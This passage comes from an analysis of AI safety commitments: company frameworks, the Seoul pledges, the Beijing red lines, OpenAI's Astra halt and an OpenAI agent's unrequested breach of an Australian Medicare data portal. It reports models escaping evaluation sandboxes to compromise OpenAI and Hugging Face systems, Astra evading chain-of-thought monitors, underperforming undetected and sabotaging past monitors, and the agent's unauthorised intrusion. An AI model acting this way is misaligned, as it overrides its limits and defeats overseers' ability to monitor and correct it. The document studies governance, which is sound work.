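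Anthropic also counted one survey respondent as a "no" on whether Opus 4.6 was likely to become a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The respondent had never directly answered that question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assumed that Anthropic would revise the report to make this clear. METR published both versions of its review and recommended the original, which assessed the report as METR had first received it. Correcting the count would not make the survey much stronger evidence, because the survey was small.

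METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk, but the evidence that persuaded METR came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

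The next report, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its products and internal systems, according to Benzinga (2026). The Decoder had earlier put the share at over 90 percent. Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

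According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed that one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

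The report covered "Model 2", an internal system apparently more powerful than Anthropic's best released model. The company did not plan to release it but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

METR also read the private version, which was less certain that the speed-up was below twofold. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic told the public that its research had sped up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a 1.97-fold speed-up, and thought that "roughly two" would have informed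 the public better than "less than two".

That criticism seems fair. The sentence Anthropic published matched its central estimate, but a reader would have thought the company was safely below a threshold that it privately thought it might have crossed.

### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out these terms and the main results.

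METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate it could publish came from Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI built to combine many benchmarks into one score. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

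Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

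Cotra, who took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable, but a point estimate of 1.9 with so wide an interval cannot show whether she is right. The policy's condition on what caused the doubling is easier to meet, because it requires only that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of it.

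On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold but had not found that any current model exceeded it. It also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without meaningful human oversight. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, on the Chinese site DoNews, that the company was considering changing the policy to preserve human control.

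Eight days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had stated in a published document that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns where the company's research is heading.

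They do make it unclear what Anthropic is now required to do. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If the company as a whole has crossed it but no existing model has, the rule, read literally, does not yet require a review. The conditional duty to delay is broader because it also covers a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop", but it still requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

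### What states would have to agree on

States that wanted to share this trigger would have to choose a baseline, and existing baselines differ. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy used 2018 to 2024, while METR used March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra's summary of METR's finding compares the past year with the year before, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares the current pace with the pace a year ago.

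The choice of baseline period affects the result because progress was uneven even before AI did much of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Later progress looks faster against a baseline from before those models than against one that includes them. A treaty could fix the dates, the index and the list of developers in an annex, but each party could work out in advance which choices would delay triggering its own commitments.

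The treaty would also have to deal with measurement uncertainty. Anthropic's threshold of two lies well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is another case of Karnofsky's grey zone, where whether anyone has to act on the evidence depends on who carries the burden of proof.

Most of the evidence is inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of internal models rule out that interpretation. An inspector without access to unreleased systems would therefore tend to notice the acceleration late.

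Even an evaluator with access may be unable to publish the evidence it sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible and would weigh more heavily between rival states, because evidence that a country has learned to speed up its research may also show others how to do it. METR was able to publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. An international inspectorate might work on similar terms, but a suspicious government would then have to accept its finding without seeing the evidence. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report, which would not help a foreign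 party.

Even with full access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

Once every new model passes a test, the results no longer show how close the trigger is, and this is when the parties most need to know. Anthropic went from fixed tests to a staff survey, and then to estimates of its own rate of progress. Outsiders find these estimates much harder to check than a test score. Harder tests would help for a while, and METR has continued to build and run evaluations. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

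Measurement also takes time. On 5 November, METR published its view of the models Anthropic had in mid-July, sixteen weeks earlier. If the pace of progress had doubled, those sixteen weeks brought as much progress as thirty-two weeks did before. Anthropic's threshold allows for such delays by counting what the company expects as well as what it observes. But this brings back the forecasts that if-then commitments were supposed to make unnecessary. A government that doubts AI will improve itself could look at the same data as its rival and honestly say that it does not expect a doubling.

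The share of code that AI writes, which drafters might prefer because inspectors can count it, is a poor measure of the pace of research. It had passed 90 percent at Anthropic while the company still believed that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. The share could still trigger a lighter obligation. In its policy, Anthropic suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses. Under a treaty, such a threshold could require a state to notify the others and admit inspectors while the tests still distinguish one model from the next.

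## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic wrote its policy on its own initiative. In May 2024 sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, made a similar promise together at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Ministers there agreed to work out shared thresholds for dangerous AI. Most of the companies later published frameworks, but with very different triggers and responses. Governments do not appear to have agreed on a single threshold since.

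### The company pledge

Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that threshold. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, the companies were to give details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

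On its face, this is a stronger promise than Anthropic's current policy. The required response covers development as well as deployment, and there is no exception for when competitors are careless. But each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. A company could therefore keep the promise and still build almost anything, by setting a high enough threshold or by judging its safeguards to be adequate.

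Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names thirteen of the sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China. Five of the thirteen (IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are not on METR's list of the twelve companies with published policies at the end of 2025. The pledge included no penalty for failing to publish.

The Seoul summit can also account for at most nine of the twelve existing policies, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its first version four days before the summit opened. It may have sped up some revisions, since the version history on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates the second version to 4 February 2025, days before the French summit.

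### The ministers' promise

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The signatories were to agree on when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without appropriate safeguards, for instance by helping someone build biological or chemical weapons. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) gives evasion of human oversight as another example and reports that China attended the ministers' session but did not join the agreement.

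The ministers had promised to negotiate a trigger, without saying what anyone would have to do when a model met it.

France and India, which hosted the next two summits, had both signed the statement, but neither summit focused much on thresholds. The Paris meeting of February 2025 had a much broader agenda, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The New Delhi meeting of February 2026 focused on access to AI and its benefits for development. Neither meeting seems to have produced a shared threshold.

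A separate Seoul document about testing led to more action. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the signatories said they intended to make their technical methods compatible and to share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks. A network of government AI safety institutes first met that November and has since run joint tests of models. Its work could give a treaty a method of measurement. Governments would still have to decide which test results are unacceptable, a decision they have left to the companies.

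### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) both rely on capability triggers, but they attach different duties to them.

| Clause | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with triggers | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | The same areas, plus radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation and misalignment |
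| Levels | High and Critical | Tracked Capability Level for significant harm, Critical Capability Level for severe harm |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Safeguards before release | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Enough to reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable level" |
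| Halt to development | At Critical, until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security | No explicit duty; development may continue if security is adequate |
| Rival model with weak safeguards | The company may lower its own safeguards on stated conditions | The company may count the rival model as a reason to think its own adds little risk |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the word "critical" for different levels of capability. In biology, OpenAI's High level covers a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known weapons, compared with the tools available in 2021. Its Critical level is much higher and requires a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level is closer to OpenAI's High. It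 covers a model whose help to people with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Two governments could therefore each promise to act at the "critical" level and mean quite different models.

The triggers for automated research differ even more. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a fivefold speed-up, meaning a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's lower level requires AI progress to be "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number, and its higher level requires a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost. If METR is right that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, the same speed-up at OpenAI would fall far short of the fivefold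 threshold, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether it counted as "substantially accelerating".

The Seoul pledge let companies choose their own triggers, so these differences were consistent with it. But they show that the ministers would have found little common ground if they had tried to build a shared threshold from company policies.

### Who decides, and what they must do

OpenAI runs automated tests with thresholds set in advance, and may follow them with slower studies such as laboratory trials or outside assessments. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members to one-year terms. The chief executive may overrule the group or decide without it. A committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

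Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer about authority. Its governance section is a single paragraph that refers to responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" but does not identify who accepts the remaining risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the new lower-level triggers and stronger security standard but calls the governance section thin and notes that external accountability is limited.

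Google DeepMind has a safety margin because it sets alert thresholds below each Critical Capability Level. When a model reaches a threshold, staff assess how close it is to the level itself and draw up a response plan. If the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may simply move the threshold. That is reasonable when the first setting was too cautious, but a company under pressure to release could misuse this option. A treaty that copied the arrangement would need someone other than the company to approve the change.

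Once a model reaches a misuse level, Google DeepMind must reduce the risk before external release, and at the Critical level it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. It need not apply these deployment safeguards for internal use or further development. Only inadequate security for the model weights can block development, and the company may use less security than its framework recommends if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models.

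At Seoul, the companies promised not to develop a model whose risk they could not keep below the threshold. Google DeepMind's framework is compatible with this promise only because the company has decided that continued development poses an acceptable risk if security is adequate. OpenAI's framework is closer to the pledge's wording, since at all three of its Critical levels it requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard.

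### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and publish information to support that claim.

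These conditions are stricter than the escape clause Anthropic adopted in October 2024, which could apply when a competitor was merely on track to pass a threshold. But they would still let the standard fall a long way, because if every developer followed the rule, each would only have to be somewhat more careful than the least careful company.

When the Safety Advisory Group ordinarily judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and their safeguards. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence the decision without OpenAI having to formally invoke the escape clause, meet its conditions or announce anything.

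Google DeepMind openly allows itself to conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a similarly capable model with few safeguards is already publicly available. OpenAI's ordinary procedure allows the same conclusion without adopting it openly. Google DeepMind does not have to announce when it relies on this reasoning or remain stricter than the rival developer. It argues, much as Anthropic does, that some safeguards benefit society far less unless the whole industry adopts them, especially the security it recommends for a model that could automate AI research.

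The reasoning is sound for a single release, because a dangerous capability that anyone can already get is hard to take back. But when several companies apply it in turn, each release makes the next one look less harmful. A treaty could address this by letting a party relax its safeguards only after the other parties had examined the rival model and failed to get it withdrawn.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the High level

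OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. Under the framework, a High cybersecurity rating requires the company to secure the model weights and have safeguards against misuse in place before external release. The company must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale. High ratings in biology and self-improvement do not carry this last requirement.

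OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the layers of safeguards that followed: training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that screen its use, and later investigation to find and disrupt threats. For GPT-5.6, the company added classifiers that examine the model's internal activity and used automated attacks to search for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request.

It is harder to say how well these measures worked. On a set of jailbreak tests that OpenAI later reported, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking. Other layers might have caught many of the rest, so the figure may understate the overall protection. But the framework contains no number to judge that protection against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique written when version 2 came out, had already objected that without a stated level of assurance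 the document "isn't much of a commitment".

A more serious gap appeared in the summer of 2026, during OpenAI's internal evaluations of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full danger, and the models got past the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident.

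Those safeguards were a condition of deployment, but the models escaped during an evaluation. A clause with a capability trigger requires someone to run such evaluations, often with the protections turned down, so it also has to set security rules for the tests.

### Astra and the duty to halt

The halt clause came into play a few weeks later, on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates that conclusion to the previous night, after several days of evaluations. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until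 the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, although the framework uses the word "halt".

Some of the restraint was substantial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. The company also held back its largest planned run while smaller ones continued. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

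However, the two-week pause, one of the broadest stops of the summer, followed the Hugging Face incident. The framework's halt clause depends only on capabilities, so it did not oblige OpenAI to stop because of something its models had done. The pause was outside the company's if-then commitment, as Anthropic's six-week delay would be in November.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, after gathering stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, a software component that runs code in web browsers. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected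 browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when its duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out the capability, OpenAI fell short, because some training and evaluation of Astra continued. If it began with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI did not have to halt, because it had by then described the safeguards it thought sufficient. The framework's text supports the later date, so OpenAI probably complied with the letter of it, although the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that the company only forecasts will reach Critical.

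That is a weakness in the clause, because a developer that controls the date of the finding can finish its safeguards first and never have to halt. This does reward early preparation, and the delays to Astra were real. But a rival state would want the duty to begin at the first warning, with a fixed period for reaching a final decision.

The condition for resuming development depends just as much on OpenAI, since development may continue once the company has written its own Critical standard. The framework sets out detailed security practices only for the High level, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. In mid-August the company was still promising to "evolve" the framework, and no new version seems to have appeared before the release. OpenAI explained its safeguards in blog posts instead.

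OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation and less than four weeks after the first warning. At first, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking capabilities. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden requests in the jailbreak tests. In a simulation of the conditions behind the Hugging Face incident, it never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried to in 56 percent of runs.

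However, one of the safeguards had become less dependable. OpenAI monitors a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI judged that Astra's better behaviour overall made the release acceptable. The framework gave no outside judge a say in that decision, though one might have agreed with it.

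The most precise commitment from the episode concerns behaviour. If OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The rule works because the people on call can see the logs and switch the system off, which inspectors from another country probably could not do.

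### Outside judges and penalties

Neither the Seoul pledge nor the two companies' frameworks give an outside body the power to decide whether a company has crossed its threshold. OpenAI will work with outside evaluators when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and such evaluators are available. It said in August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra, but they could only inform its decision. Google DeepMind involves external experts "as needed". If one of its models reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities, which is a weaker promise than a government might expect.

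A company that breaks its commitments faces few consequences beyond embarrassment. OpenAI's employees can report suspected violations, and the company promises to investigate them and correct those it confirms. Both companies can also rewrite their triggers and responses, so either could remove an inconvenient duty before breaking it. California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to publishing such frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules.

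Publication still has some value, because outsiders could compare the word "halt" in OpenAI's published framework with what the company did in August. But the comparison relies almost entirely on OpenAI's own account of its tests, pauses and reasons for resuming.

In its paper on democratic governance, OpenAI now asks governments to harmonise the rules on transparency and accountability and to strengthen public institutions that can evaluate models before release. These institutions could make some of the judgements that the Seoul pledge left to the companies. They would still need a threshold to judge against, and the ministers have not yet kept their promise to agree on one.

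## The published red lines and an AI agent's breach of an Australian health data portal

In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, a group of leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a statement in Beijing that proposed shared limits for AI. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, although nobody had told it to. The breach did little direct harm, but its dates are well documented, so it makes a good test of the scientists' wording.

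### The Beijing statement

The scientists met as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS published a statement containing five red lines, which its signatories expected to extend at later meetings.

| Red line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, which includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability | Ability |
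| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence unduly | Action |
| Weapons | Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Effect on users, or action |
| Cyberattacks | Autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Ability |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | Ability |

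In a laboratory, a model could cross the three lines about ability without hurting anyone. The line on deception protects the other four, because a system that can mislead its testers can also hide that it has crossed another line. OpenAI's Astra came close to the deception line in tests where it evaded monitoring when instructed to and underperformed without being detected, though it is debatable whether it could do so "consistently".

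The scientists proposed enforcing the lines through an international audit of each country's AI rules. Access to global markets would depend on the result. The auditors would examine laws, and domestic regulators would examine the models. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The scientists also wanted researchers to work out how to test for each line before there was a meaningful risk of crossing it, and asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

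The market condition would give governments a strong reason to pass good laws if other countries were willing to apply it. It is doubtful that they would apply it to the United States or China, which matter most because they are home to most of the leading developers. A country that shut out either one would lose much of the world's best AI. An audit of national laws is also a slow way to deal with a single dangerous model. The scientists did not say who would decide that a system had crossed a line, or what its developer would then have to do.

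### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers offered examples rather than a final list. These would forbid governments to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI, and developers to release, without control, hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. They would also forbid the development of systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. The organisers wanted governments to build on the companies' voluntary commitments and hold every advanced developer to shared thresholds, roughly as the ministers had promised at Seoul.

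Critics replied that hardly any of the examples marked a clear line. AI arguably helps with weapons of mass destruction already, and models improve gradually on tests of self-replication, with no obvious point at which to act. Supporters of the Call answered that an arbitrary threshold can still be useful. Nuclear regulators had to pick a tolerable yearly chance of an accident, though no number was the natural choice. This is a good answer to the complaint about arbitrariness, but engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of its parts, and nobody can yet do anything similar for an AI model.

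Governments had not reached the agreement by 5 December 2026 and are very unlikely to do so before the year ends. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has in effect proposed a later date. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. As a starting point, he suggested that countries agree on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

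Guterres told the Security Council the next day that cooperation meant common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and "the safeguards those risks demand" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These correspond fairly well to a trigger, a method of measurement and a required response, so his request was closer to an if-then commitment than the Beijing list is. However, he left the content of each part to the member states and did not propose a halt.

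His timetable looks optimistic. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with talks between China and the United States running alongside it (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The two governments therefore disagree about where to negotiate and whether global rules are a good idea.

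Trump and Xi did agree on one limit in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders accepted that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two countries had earlier accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons. This is a red line on the use of AI, but Bessent described no way of checking compliance and no consequence for breaking it.

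### What happened to the Medicare portal

The agent was an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use for aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. It gained unauthorised access to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

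The government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or kept a way to regain access.

In late November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew what and when. The dates below are in Australian time; the breach happened on 18 June in US time.

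| Stage of the delay | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

Each stage has a different cause. OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Australia's security agencies did not detect it. After finding the breach, OpenAI waited about four weeks before writing to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news took another four days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials.

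A treaty that required notice within, say, three days of discovery would have shortened only the middle stage. It would also give developers some reason to search less thoroughly for incidents, since the deadline would run only from discovery. To shorten the first stage, the treaty would have to require developers to monitor agents while they work. OpenAI adopted something like this for its most capable models later in the summer, with the 30-minute alarm rule. The last nine days of delay occurred within the Australian government, and a designated contact in each country would probably have prevented most of that delay.

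Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may have been compromised and that Albanese had also raised the breach in a speech at the UN.

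The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. It also set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. It now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's agencies had missed the intrusion.

OpenAI had announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such incidents a week before the breach became public. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The company deserves credit for publishing them, but it still decides what to look for and when to tell the people affected.

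### Did the agent cross the Beijing line?

The line on cyberattacks concerns an AI system's ability to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm. The agent clearly acted autonomously, but the breach fell well short of serious harm. Neither access to aggregate statistics that the government later published nor the cost of rebuilding one portal is equivalent to a serious financial loss. If the line forbids attacks that cause such harm, the agent did not cross it.

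But the scientists wrote that no AI system should "be able to" carry out such attacks, so the breach matters only as evidence of an ability, and it is fairly weak evidence. Marles compared the portal's protection to a fence that was not "particularly high", and an agent that got past it may fail against a bank or a power company. OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical on 1 September is much stronger evidence. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, and a model that can do this could very probably cause serious losses. On this reading, a model crossed the Beijing line in September at the latest, and OpenAI later released it. The company could reply that the released system, with its safeguards, cannot do what the bare model can. The scientists' wording does not specify whether the line applies to the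 bare model or to the released system.

The line does not mention intent, which seems wise. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", and an investigator would need the company's logs to assess what the agent was aiming at. If lack of intent were a defence, it would excuse cases in which a developer has lost control. Criminal liability, by contrast, usually depends on what a person intended or recklessly ignored, so the Australian inquiry could find that nobody committed an offence even if everyone agrees that the event was unacceptable.

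Human instruction is harder to set aside, because "autonomously" can mean that no human chose the target or that no human helped carry out the attack. The Medicare breach was autonomous in both senses. If a criminal told an agent to rob a bank and then left it to work, the attack would be autonomous only in the second sense. The bank would lose as much if no one had ordered the robbery, so a drafter might want the line to cover both cases, but the responses should differ. If someone gave the order, the police need to find that person and the developer needs to stop others from doing the same. An agent that breaks in unasked may do so again for any user with an innocent request. Marles identified the lack of instruction as the problem when he said that the agent "wasn't asked to".

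A simpler line against any unauthorised entry into someone else's computer would clearly have covered the Medicare case. But it would also cover trivial incidents, and states would be unlikely to agree to halt a model's development over each one. The severity condition solves that problem but leaves out near misses, which Guterres wants countries to share information about. A treaty could use both, requiring notification after any unauthorised entry and restrictions after serious harm.

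Under the Beijing scheme, only domestic regulators could judge the case. Because OpenAI is American, that would have meant an American regulator, and Australia would have had no formal part in judging an attack on its own system. In practice, OpenAI had nearly all the evidence. Australian officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until the company briefed them on 22 September, twelve days after its email. International auditors might later have treated the case as a sign that American rules were too weak, but no such auditors exist.

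### What response did anyone owe?

The Beijing statement created no duties, since its signatories were scientists. The Seoul pledge has no rule for incidents, and the halt in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends only on capabilities. The framework's safeguards for internal use may have applied if the agent ran on a model rated High in cybersecurity. But those safeguards are precautions and don't specify what the company owes a victim when they fail.

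Ordinary law does not obviously fill the gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines these mostly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, and a breach of a statistics portal is far less serious. Any report would also go to California, not Australia. Albanese called the delay unacceptable, but that is a political judgement, and the legal consequences depend on the inquiry. So the most clearly documented case of an AI agent breaking into a government system seems to have triggered no commitment made in advance. The response was improvised, apart from whatever OpenAI did under a disclosure framework it had only just introduced.

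### The US-China incident channel

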